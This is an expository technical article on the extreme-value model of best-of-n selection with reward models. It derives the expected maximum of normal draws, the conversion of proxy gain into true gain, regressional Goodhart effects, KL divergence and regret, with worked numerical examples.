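# The extreme-value model of proxy and true reward under best-of-n selection

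## Best-of-n selection and the assumptions of the model

Best-of-n selection gets a better output from an AI model without retraining it. A program draws n candidate outputs independently from the same source, gives each one a score, called the *proxy reward*, and keeps the candidate with the highest score. The proxy reward stands in for the *true reward*, written V, which is the quality the user wants but which usually nobody can measure at the moment of choosing. The extreme-value model uses probability theory to forecast how much the selection increases true reward. It is named after the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random draws.

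Suppose someone asks a language model why the night sky is dark. The model writes 16 answers, which differ because it samples its words partly at random. A second network, the reward model, takes the question and each answer and outputs a score. The program returns the answer with the highest score. This process doesn't change the language model, but it takes 16 times as much computation to write the answers as to write one, plus the computation for scoring.

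### Where the method came into use

Best-of-n was used early on with language models to test how well automatic scorers hold up under strong optimisation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used each scorer to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries and looked at how people rated the winners. The quality of summaries picked by ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, peaked sooner and at a much lower level than the quality of those picked by their reward models.

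A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) made selection part of the system. WebGPT answered questions by searching the web, and its largest version wrote 64 answers and kept one. People preferred the selected answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. Retraining the language model by reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model reached only 58%.

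*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes best-of-n selection as widely used, and it is easiest to see in coding. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, in ordinary runs. The figure rose to 82.0% when the company sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke visible tests and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. In June 2025 OpenAI gave its coding tool Codex a Best-of-N feature that lets the user choose among several responses (forum post, *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*). The code editor Cursor added an automatic judge that December.

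The selector can be a general language model instead of a purpose-built reward model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), general language models chose among 4, 8, 20 or 40 responses, and a larger independent model graded the choice. The chosen response beat a single response in all 32 settings. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) applies selection to individual actions of a long-running agent.

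### Why the picker is imperfect

Developers usually train a reward model on human comparisons. People mark the better of two answers, and the network learns to output scores whose difference predicts the choice. Stiennon and colleagues explained that the resulting model is imperfect because the network has limited capacity and is trained on a small amount of data from a narrow range of summaries. The labels are also noisy. Their hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

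Some of the errors are systematic. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the improved version about two-thirds of the time, compared with about three-quarters for people. The same model scored a post's title printed twice higher than the title printed once in roughly 42% of cases.

Errors like these may do little harm when there is only one answer to judge, but when 16 answers compete, one can win because of an error in its favour.

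Experiments that measure the harm from selecting on a proxy need a substitute for true reward, called the *gold reward*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate it. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, used tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check correctness. Neither substitute is quite the same as true reward. Even human preferences can miss what people care about, as OpenAI acknowledges in its explanation of the method.

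### The statistics the model needs

In a smaller hypothetical case, an expert has marked each of five answers out of 100, so we know the true reward, which is usually unknown.

| Answer | True reward (marks) | Proxy reward (score) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | −1 |
| B | 55 | −3 |
| C | 60 | 0 |
| D | 65 | 3 |
| E | 75 | 1 |

The *mean* is the average, which is 60 marks for true reward and 0 for the score. The *standard deviation* measures how far values typically lie from their mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The marks lie 15, 5, 0, 5 and 15 away from 60, so their standard deviation is 10. For the scores it is 2. Dividing each distance from the mean by the standard deviation makes the two columns comparable. Answer D is 1.5 standard deviations above average on score, but only 0.5 above average on marks.

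The *correlation*, written ρ, measures how closely the two columns move together along a straight line. It is the average, across all the answers, of the product of each answer's two positions in standard deviations. Here ρ is 0.6. A value of 1 would mean that the score tracks the marks perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relationship. In this example the program keeps D, which is 5 marks better than a random pick would be on average and 10 marks worse than E, the best answer.

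A *normal distribution* is a bell curve. About 68% of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean, 95% fall within two, and about one in 740 lies more than three above it. A value's *quantile* is the share of the distribution below it, so a draw two standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution is at quantile 0.977. The winner in best-of-n selection usually comes from a high quantile. With 16 candidates, its quantile is about 0.94 on average. Gui and colleagues point out that with 64 candidates, about half of all winners come from the top 1%.

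### The model and its four assumptions

For one prompt, each candidate i has a random pair of rewards (S_i, V_i), where S_i is its proxy reward and V_i is its true reward. The n pairs are independent draws from one bivariate normal distribution with means μ_S and μ_V, standard deviations σ_S and σ_V, and correlation ρ. Best-of-n selection keeps the candidate with the highest S. The *proxy gain* is the average S of the kept candidate minus μ_S. The *true gain*, which the model is meant to forecast, is the average V of the kept candidate minus μ_V.

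The model is often easier to think about if the proxy is rescaled so that one extra unit of true reward adds one unit of proxy reward on average. Rescaling doesn't change which answer is picked. The proxy is then the true reward plus an *error*, which the model assumes is normal noise, independent of V, with standard deviation σ_V √(1/ρ² − 1). In the five-answer case, one point of score converts to 8.3 marks, so D's score is equivalent to 85 marks, 20 more than its true 65. The errors for A to E are +6.7, −20, 0, +20 and −6.7, with a standard deviation of 13.3 marks. So at a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation of the error is a third larger than that of true reward.

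The model rests on four assumptions, and each can fail without the others.

1. The candidates are independent draws from one source. A language model that has its first answer in view while writing the second breaks this, and so does a tool that sets different models to work on the same task. When an agent selects at every turn, candidates for one action can be independent, but each chosen action alters the situation in which the next set arises.
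2. Proxy reward and true reward each follow a normal distribution. For the proxy this costs little. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so an analyst can stretch them into a bell curve without changing a single pick. True reward allows no such freedom, because its units are the ones people care about. A correctness check that returns only 0 or 1 is about as far from a bell curve as a quantity can be.
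3. The relation between them is a straight line. Among candidates with proxy reward s, the average true reward is μ_V + ρ (σ_V/σ_S)(s − μ_S), so each extra point of score is worth the same at the top of the range as in the middle. Gao and colleagues give an example of how this goes wrong: longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, and stop being better beyond some length that the data never reached.
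4. The error does not depend on true reward. Bad answers must get scores as accurate as good answers do, with no more scatter. This one is easy to overlook. Gui and colleagues show that normally distributed error can still push selection below a random pick if the error varies most among the worst candidates.

The list is partly redundant. If both rewards are normal and the error is fully independent of V, the straight line follows. The straight line has its own entry because a bend in it is the most visible failure in real data and can have several causes.

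Under these assumptions, if ρ is above zero, true reward keeps rising with n, ever more slowly but without limit. A reliable fall in a measured curve is therefore enough to reject the model. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward rise and then fall as they optimised harder, and concluded that the noise must have violated the assumptions or that some other mechanism was at work. A rise is much weaker evidence for the model, because the curve also rises for small n in many cases where one of the assumptions fails.

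### Why shared biases cancel

D still wins if every score in the table rises by 3 points. If a reward model has a constant bias b on some prompt, perhaps because it scores all medical writing too low, each candidate's score becomes S_i + b, so the order stays the same and the program returns the same answer. Any difficulty that affects all the candidates equally cancels in the same way. Stiennon and colleagues listed this invariance, which holds for any order-preserving change to the scores, among the attractions of best-of-n.

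Training a reward model on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt determines only the difference between their scores. In WebGPT, a one-point gap meant about a 73% chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer, whatever the two scores were. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that such raw scores are not comparable across prompts, and Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the unselected outputs averaged zero.

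A bias in the reward model cancels only when it affects every candidate equally. If the model favours longer answers, this makes no difference when all 16 answers are 200 words long, but when they range from 40 to 400 words, the preference is part of the error and helps decide which answer wins. For the same reason, ρ has to be the correlation among candidates for one prompt. Pooling many prompts can produce a high correlation merely because easy questions get both high true rewards and high proxy scores, which doesn't help in choosing between 16 answers to the same question.

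### Regressional Goodhart

Even when all four assumptions hold, the winner tends to be worse than its score suggests. Selecting on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, an effect that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) named *regressional Goodhart* in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Their simplest version is the model above, in which the measure equals the goal plus normal noise. A candidate with a very high measure probably has a high goal value and probably also lucky noise. In the five-answer contest, D won with an error of +20 marks, while E lost with an error of −6.7. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player.

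The name refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three other ways this happens. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, and in adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different aims exploits the measure. The extreme-value model contains only regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* rates it the easiest to beat. Both can be true, because stronger selection cannot remove the noise, but anyone who knows ρ can discount the score in advance. The forecast is that discounted score.

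### The order of work

A forecast starts with the *expected maximum*, m_n, which is the average of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). It grows roughly with the square root of 2 log n. The correlation between proxy and true reward and the spread of true reward are then used to convert m_n into the true gain, and dividing the true gain by the proxy gain gives the real fraction. Both results are only as accurate as these inputs, so the correlation and spread have to be measured on the reward model and kind of prompt in question.

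The next step is to check how often very large errors occur and whether the size of the error changes with true reward, because these determine whether the normal formulas apply. It makes sense to compare the forecast with a measured best-of-n curve only after these checks, since otherwise a mismatch could have too many explanations. The last step is to choose n. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* that larger values of n can amplify errors in the score, so the compute needed for extra samples is not the only reason to limit n.

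## Computing the expected top proxy score

When the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ_S and standard deviation σ_S, the top score among n candidates averages μ_S + σ_S m_n, so the proxy gain is σ_S m_n. Suppose a reward model's scores on a prompt average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws, m_16, is 1.766, so the best of 16 answers scores 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.766 = 2.61 on average. The value of m_16 is the same for every prompt and reward model with normal scores, so only μ_S and σ_S have to come from data.

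### The exact value

The largest of n draws lies below a level z only when all n draws do. For independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the probability of that is Φ(z)^n, where Φ(z) is the share of the distribution below z. The derivative of Φ(z)^n is the probability density of the maximum, and averaging z over that density gives

m_n = ∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

The integral runs over all z, and φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at z.

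For two draws the integral is 1/√π, or 0.564. For five it is (5/(2π^1.5)) arccos(−23/27), or 1.163. *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin* (2019) reports no known closed form for general n, but a computer can evaluate the integral numerically. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares a dozen methods, recommends doing this once and storing the results in a table, and it includes a table up to n = 200.

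### Why the top score grows so slowly

The threshold that only one draw in n exceeds shows how fast the expected top score grows. It is 1.28 for n = 10, 2.33 for n = 100, 3.09 for n = 1,000 and 3.72 for n = 10,000. Each tenfold increase in n raises the threshold by less than the one before.

The height of the bell curve at z is proportional to e^(−z²/2), and the share of draws above z falls at nearly the same rate. Setting e^(−z²/2) equal to 1/n and solving for z gives √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm, as an estimate of the score that one draw in n exceeds on average. At n = 100 the estimate is 3.03, well above the true value of 2.33, because the share of draws above z is smaller than e^(−z²/2) by a factor of roughly z√(2π). On average, only 0.12 of 100 draws exceed 3.03.

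m_100 is 2.508, higher than the threshold of 2.33. About 37% of sets of 100 draws contain nothing above the threshold, but when the top draw does exceed it, the excess is often large, which raises the average.

The same √(2 ln n) is also a strict upper bound on m_n. The proof, as given in *Online Linear Optimization via Smoothing* (2014), takes a few lines. It uses Jensen's inequality: for a function that curves upward, such as the exponential, the function of an average is at most the average of the function. For any positive number t,

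e^(t m_n) ≤ average of e^(t · max) ≤ sum of the averages of e^(t Z_i) = n e^(t²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second holds because the largest of n positive numbers is at most their sum. The last is a standard fact about the normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives m_n ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2 for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where the two terms are equal and add up to √(2 ln n).

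*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) points out that this argument doesn't require the draws to be independent. They don't have to be normal either, as long as their average of e^(tX) is no larger than a normal distribution's. Such variables are called *sub-Gaussian*. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) applies the same proof to an evaluator's errors. If the errors are sub-Gaussian with scale σ, the largest among n candidates averages at most σ√(2 ln n). The largest error can therefore grow with n as fast as the top score does.

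| n | Exact m_n | Bound √(2 ln n) | Bound too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 1.177 | 109% |
| 10 | 1.539 | 2.146 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.508 | 3.035 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 3.717 | 15% |

The upper bound has the right growth rate. *Representative Action Selection* also cites a lower bound, √(ln n)/√(π ln 2), which is 48% of the upper bound at every n, so m_n grows as √(ln n), up to a constant factor. But the upper bound is a poor forecast of the proxy gain, which it overstates by a third at n = 16 and by about 15% at n = 1,000.

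Dependence between candidates lowers the expected maximum. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) notes that, for large n, the expected maximum of normal draws is highest when they are independent. If all the candidates continue the same half-finished draft and every pair of scores has correlation r, the shared part of the scores averages to zero, so the expected maximum is √(1 − r) m_n. At r = 0.5, selection gives 71% of the gain shown in the table.

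### Two better approximations

Writing a for √(2 ln n), a more accurate formula is

m_n ≈ a − (ln ln n + ln 4π)/(2a) + 0.577/a

The number 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. At n = 100, a is 3.035, the second term is 0.669 and the third is 0.190, so the estimate is 2.556. The exact value is 2.508, so the error drops from 21% to 2%. At n = 1,000 the formula is about 1% too high.

The approximation is much less accurate for small n, 6% too high at n = 10 and 33% too high at n = 2. Adding further terms reduces the error, and *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013) derives them for the first part of the formula. The next term subtracts another 0.037 at n = 100, which brings the estimate to 2.520, but by that point it is easier to use the table.

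For a spreadsheet, the approximation that Gunnar Blom published in 1958 is easier and usually better:

m_n ≈ Φ⁻¹((n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25))

Φ⁻¹ converts a quantile into a number of standard deviations, and most spreadsheets have a built-in function for it. The winner's average quantile is n/(n + 1), but converting that average directly gives too low an answer, 2.33 at n = 100. This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises more and more steeply near 1, so winners from very high quantiles raise the average score more than the others lower it. Blom's fractions correct for this by using a slightly higher quantile.

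The result is 0.589 at n = 2, 1.547 at n = 10, 2.499 at n = 100 and 3.227 at n = 1,000. The last three are within about half a percent of the exact values. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, replacing 0.375 with π/8 and 0.25 with 1 − π/4 is more accurate from about n = 48.

### How much one top score varies

Extreme-value theory describes how far the top score on a single prompt may lie from the average top score. Let b_n be the first two terms of the formula above, a − (ln ln n + ln 4π)/(2a). As n grows, the distribution of a × (maximum − b_n) approaches the *Gumbel distribution*, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The mean of this distribution is 0.577, which gives the third term of the formula. *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022) derives the formula in this way.

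The Gumbel distribution has a standard deviation of π/√6, or 1.28, so the standard deviation of the top score is about 1.28/√(2 ln n). This falls slowly with n, from 0.60 at n = 10 to 0.42 at n = 100 and 0.35 at n = 1,000. With 100 draws, the top score has a 90% chance of falling between 1.89 and 3.28, so one prompt is nearly useless for checking a forecast of 2.51. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard deviation to about 0.04.

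The distribution is also skewed to the right. Slightly more than half of all prompts have a top score below m_n, and a minority with unusually high scores raise the average to m_n.

The maximum of n normal draws converges slowly to the Gumbel limit. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) report an average deviation of about 3–4% for their approximation at n = 32, and their stopping rule, which depends on the approximation, requires at least 32 samples. The three-term formula has about the same error at n = 32, giving 2.135 against an exact 2.070.

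### What doubling n buys

| n | m_n | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| 4 | 1.029 | 0.465 |
| 8 | 1.424 | 0.394 |
| 16 | 1.766 | 0.342 |
| 32 | 2.070 | 0.304 |
| 64 | 2.344 | 0.274 |
| 128 | 2.595 | 0.251 |

Each doubling of n adds 0.69 to ln n, which raises √(2 ln n) by about 0.69/√(2 ln n). From n = 64 to n = 128, this approximation gives an increase of 0.24, and the exact increase in the expected top score is 0.25. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 draws adds about 0.19.

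Each doubling of n adds a little less to the expected top proxy score than the last, but requires twice as many extra answers. The first doubling requires one extra answer and adds 0.564 standard deviations. The doubling from 64 to 128 requires 64 extra answers and adds less than half as much. Six answers give 49% of the proxy gain that 128 give.

### Measuring selection in nats

Comparing best-of-n with other ways of optimising against a reward model, such as reinforcement learning, requires a measure that isn't defined in terms of n. The usual choice is the *KL divergence* of the new output distribution from the original one. This is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its original probability. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

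For best-of-n it has a simple form. A random candidate's quantile u among all candidates for the prompt is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's quantile is below u only when all n candidates' quantiles are, which has probability u^n, so its density is n u^(n−1). Selection takes no account of anything except the score, so n u^(n−1) is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of an output at quantile u. With 16 candidates, an output at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n u^(n−1)) over winners:

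KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/n among winners.

OpenAI's explanation compares best-of-n with restricting outputs to a subset. If the subset originally had probability p, the restriction produces a KL divergence of −ln p nats from the original distribution. Picking at random from the top 1/n of candidates would therefore produce ln n nats. Best-of-n produces up to one nat less because its winner sometimes comes from below the top 1/n. Since the divergence grows only logarithmically with n, large divergences require very large n. OpenAI reported that its reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before true reward began to fall, and that best-of-n would need n of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

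Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which earlier work treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if selection always returns the better output, the KL divergence from the original model is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The derivation above fails here because many candidates tie.

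The problem is negligible for longer outputs. If no single output has probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.0005 nats for n = 16 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The problem matters for one-word or multiple-choice answers.

With a normal proxy, the KL divergence and the top score are closely linked:

| n | KL (nats) | √(2·KL) | m_n | m_n lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
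| 2 | 0.193 | 0.622 | 0.564 | 9.2% |
| 10 | 1.403 | 1.675 | 1.539 | 8.1% |
| 100 | 3.615 | 2.689 | 2.508 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 3.438 | 3.241 | 5.7% |

The column √(2·KL) gives the highest average proxy score possible at each KL divergence. Shifting a standard normal distribution up by d produces a KL divergence of d²/2 nats, the smallest possible for that increase in the average. Best-of-n reaches between 91% and 94% of this maximum from n = 2 to n = 1,000. Because that percentage barely changes, the gain under a normal proxy is nearly proportional to √KL, with a slope of about 1.3 standard deviations per square root of a nat. Gao and colleagues used √KL as the horizontal scale for their fitted curves.

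### When the proxy is not normal

Real scores are often skewed or have several peaks. An analyst can still estimate the true gain by transforming the scores to follow a normal distribution and using m_n as before. Forecasting the top score in the reward model's own units is harder because it depends on the shape of the upper tail. Yano and colleagues sort tails into three classes. Light-tailed scores lead to the Gumbel limit. Heavy-tailed scores, such as Pareto-distributed ones, lead to the Fréchet distribution, and their top score grows like a power of n instead of √(ln n). Scores with a fixed maximum, such as a rating that cannot exceed 1, lead to the Weibull distribution, and their top score levels off.

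An analyst who already has more than n scores for the prompt doesn't need any theory about tails. The average top score over all subsets of size n is a good estimate, and OpenAI describes a way to compute this average from the ranks without listing the subsets. If n is larger than the sample, the analyst has to extrapolate.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, propose a method for that case. They assume only that the top part of the distribution, say the top 20%, has the shape of a normal distribution with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. The rest can have any shape. The method has four steps:

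1. Draw a pilot sample of scores for the prompt.
2. Keep the top 10%. This is half of the assumed normal region, which leaves a margin for irregularities at its edge.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores kept, and work out which normal distribution would have a top 10% like that. The top 10% of any normal distribution has a mean of μ + 1.755σ and a standard deviation of 0.411σ. So σ is the standard deviation of the kept scores divided by 0.411, and μ is their mean minus 1.755σ.
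4. Forecast the top score of N draws as μ + σ m_N.

A hypothetical pilot of 500 scores has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, with a long tail of bad answers. The top 50 scores average 4.0 and have a standard deviation of 0.5. A normal distribution fitted to those top scores has σ = 1.22 and μ = 1.87, so the forecast for the best of 1,000 is 1.87 + 1.22 × 3.241 = 5.8. Applying the normal formula to the whole sample gives a higher forecast, 1.6 + 1.5 × 3.241 = 6.5, because the bad answers inflate the overall standard deviation even though they have no chance of being selected.

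Li and colleagues checked their assumption on answers that a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, gave to competition mathematics problems. In each of two cases, they drew 5,000 scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. A normal curve fitted to all the scores had an R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) of 0.985 in one case and 0.971 in the other. Fitting only the top 20% raised these to 0.996 and 0.999. Plots for nine more cases looked similar, with irregular bodies and smooth upper tails. This is good evidence for one reward model on one kind of task, but it extends only to the best few of 5,000 scores, so a forecast for N = 100,000 would rest on the assumption alone.

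The pilot samples are the weaker part. Li and colleagues used 20 to 65 scores per case, so the top 10% contained two to seven scores. A standard deviation computed from seven such scores is typically off by about 40%, which shifts the forecast for N = 1,000 by about 0.6σ.

That was tolerable because they were using the forecast to decide which of several half-written answers should get more samples. With a budget of 500 samples per problem, choosing by the tail forecast gave a total top proxy score of 91.2 over 30 problems, compared with 61.5 when they chose by the average score. Someone who wants to compare the forecast itself with a measured top score should take a pilot of about 1,000 samples, which cuts the error in σ to around 10%.

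The method can also go wrong when a sample mixes two kinds of answer. Yano and colleagues found that correct answers to mathematics and coding problems had higher average scores, but that incorrect answers often had more widely spread scores. At high enough scores, most answers come from the group with the wider spread. If the top 10% of a pilot sample still comes mainly from the other group, the fitted σ will be too small and the forecast for a very large N will be too low.

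## Converting the proxy gain into true gain

A forecaster who knows the expected top score still has to work out how much true reward comes with it. If the two rewards are jointly normal, the answer is

true gain = ρ σ_V m_n

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward and σ_V is the standard deviation of true reward, both among candidates for the same prompt. In the five-answer case the marks had a standard deviation of 10 and the correlation was 0.6. If a language model produced normally distributed answers with those figures, the best of 16 by score would average 0.6 × 10 × 1.766 = 10.6 marks more than a random answer. A perfect scorer would gain 17.7 marks.

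The standard deviation of the proxy, σ_S, doesn't appear in the formula. It does affect the proxy gain, which is σ_S m_n.

### Deriving the formula

The derivation splits each candidate's true reward into a part that its score predicts and a remainder. The line that best predicts V from S has a slope equal to the covariance of the two rewards divided by the variance of S. That is ρσ_Vσ_S/σ_S², or ρσ_V/σ_S. If Z stands for whatever the line misses, then

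V = μ_V + ρσ_V (S − μ_S)/σ_S + Z

Z has mean zero and, with this slope, is uncorrelated with S. Z and S are jointly normal, so being uncorrelated makes them independent. The variance of Z is σ_V²(1 − ρ²), because the line accounts for the other ρ²σ_V² of V's variance.

The program picks the winner using only S, so the winner's Z is an ordinary draw that averages zero for any number of candidates. The winner's S averages μ_S + σ_S m_n. Substituting these two averages into the equation gives an average true reward of μ_V + ρσ_V m_n, and subtracting μ_V leaves the formula for the true gain, ρσ_V m_n.

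Z is easy to confuse with the error. Selection favours candidates with a positive error, but it can't favour candidates with a high Z.

The formula for true gain does not need the full model. *Concomitants of Order Statistics from Morgenstern Family* (Scaria, 2003) cites a result by Yang from 1977 that, for any joint distribution, the winner's average V equals the average of the conditional mean of V at the top score. So the formula holds whenever the scores are normal and the conditional mean of V is a straight line in the score, even if the scatter around that line is uneven or skewed. Whether the line stays straight should be checked in the data. For a set of prompts, the average true gain is m_n times the average of ρσ_V, so prompts on which all the answers are equally good contribute nothing.

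### What "the real fraction" means

The real fraction is the true gain divided by the proxy gain, which equals ρσ_V/σ_S. The expected maximum appears in both gains and cancels, so under this model the real fraction is the same for every n ≥ 2.

The fraction depends on the units. In the example with marks, the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, so the proxy gain for 16 answers is 3.5 points and the "fraction" is 3 marks per point. To get a unitless fraction, an analyst has to put both rewards on a common scale, usually in one of three ways.

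An analyst who standardises both rewards divides each by its own standard deviation. Both standard deviations become 1, and the real fraction is ρ.

Another option is to scale the proxy so that it equals true reward plus independent noise with standard deviation σ_ε. The score then has variance σ_V² + σ_ε², so ρ² = σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_ε²) and the score's standard deviation is σ_V/ρ. The real fraction is therefore ρ², the share of score variance that comes from true reward.

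A calibrated proxy replaces each score with the average true reward of candidates that have that score. Statisticians call this a shrunken estimate, because it pulls each score towards the mean. The calibrated proxy has standard deviation ρσ_V, so the real fraction of its gain is 1.

Take σ_V = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and n = 16. The correlation is 1/√2, or 0.707.

| Scale of the proxy | Standard deviation | Proxy gain | True gain | Real fraction |
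|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward plus noise | 1.414 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| Standardised | 1 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Calibrated | 0.707 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The true gain is 1.25 in every row because rescaling the scores doesn't change which answer scores highest. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxy scores after running their experiments and noted that this had no effect on best-of-n.

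So "half of the gain is real", "71% of the gain is real" and "all of the gain is real" can all be correct descriptions of one selection, but mixing them can give the wrong answer. For example, multiplying a proxy gain of 2.50 by ρ gives 1.77, which is the gain a perfect scorer would achieve and 41% more than the actual true gain.

The same thing happens to a single score. Answer D in the five-answer case scored 3, which converts to 85 marks on the true-reward-plus-noise scale. Its calibrated score is 60 + 3 × 3 = 69 marks, and its true mark was 65.

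Published figures need the same care. In the theoretical analysis of *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) call σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_ε²), which is ρ², the degree of overoptimisation, although a higher value means a better proxy. Gao and colleagues suggest reading the gap between the slopes of their proxy and gold curves as the amount of regressional Goodhart. But they had rescaled each proxy to predict the gold model's preferences as well as possible, which already shrinks a noisy proxy, and had separately divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. The ratio of those slopes is therefore neither ρ nor ρ², so their plots don't show the correlation.

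### Why true reward never falls under this model

Gao and colleagues proved an identity for a proxy that equals true reward plus independent noise. True reward has to be normal. If the noise ε has mean μ_ε, the average true reward among candidates with score s is

μ_V + (s − μ_V − μ_ε) × σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_ε²)

The identity is exact when the noise is also normal. It is then the regression line from the derivation above, since the covariance between V and V + ε is σ_V². Gao and colleagues describe optimisation effort as divided between true reward and noise in proportion to their variances. The variances are equal in the worked example, so the proxy gain of 2.50 consists of 1.25 of true reward and 1.25 of noise.

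They also proved an approximate version for noise with any distribution that stays within a small distance δ of its mean. Suppose both means are zero and a candidate scores c, well above average. Its true reward could be slightly below c with positive noise, or slightly above c with negative noise. The bell curve of true reward is falling at c, so more candidates have true rewards just below c than just above it, and the noise is more likely to be positive. The density falls at a proportional rate of c/σ_V², which makes the average noise about cσ_ε²/σ_V². Subtracting this from c gives the same result as the identity, with an error that shrinks faster than the variance of the noise as the noise gets smaller.

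The multiplier σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_ε²) is positive however large the noise is, so a higher score always means a higher average true reward. Drawing another candidate either raises the top score or leaves it unchanged. Average true reward therefore rises with each added candidate, and more noise only slows the rise.

With bounded noise this argument has a gap. The approximation concerns a fixed score as the noise becomes smaller, whereas best-of-n keeps moving to higher scores while the noise stays the same. A short calculation closes it. For normal true reward and any independent noise, the slope of average true reward against score is

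1 − (variance of the noise among candidates with that score)/σ_V²

If the noise stays within δ of its mean, its variance is at most δ², so the slope is positive whenever δ is smaller than σ_V. True reward can fall only if, among candidates with some given score, the noise varies more than true reward does across all candidates. Normal noise never does this, but heavy-tailed noise can.

### How much the winner's true reward varies

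The formula gives an average over many selections. For one prompt, the winner's true reward has a variance of

σ_V²(1 − ρ²) + ρ²σ_V² × (variance of the top score in standard units)

The first term of the variance comes from Z and the second from the top score, which varies from one set of candidates to the next. For 16 candidates, the variance of the top standard score is 0.295. In the worked example, the winner's true reward has a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.80, compared with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for a random candidate. Even with unlimited candidates, the standard deviation would not fall below 0.71, because selection does not affect Z.

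The winner can have a lower true reward than the average candidate. At ρ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, the chance of this is exactly 1/(n + 1), or about 6% for 16 candidates. At that correlation, V gives equal weight to the top proxy score and the independent standard normal noise Z, so the winner falls below average when Z is less than minus the top score. By symmetry, this is as likely as a seventeenth draw beating the best of 16.

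The gold score for a single prompt can change unevenly as n grows. For one riddle in the appendix of Gao and colleagues, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold score fell and then rose while the proxy score only rose. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which suggests that gold rewards are imperfect too. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard deviation in the worked example from 0.80 to 0.08, and a comparison with the forecast begins to be informative.

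### Regret

*Regret* is the true reward of the best candidate in the set minus the true reward of the one that the program picked. The best of n candidates by true reward averages σ_V m_n above the mean, so the average regret is

(1 − ρ) σ_V m_n

In the worked example:

| n | Best candidate | Selected candidate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.399 | 0.165 |
| 16 | 1.766 | 1.249 | 0.517 |
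| 128 | 2.595 | 1.835 | 0.760 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 2.292 | 0.949 |

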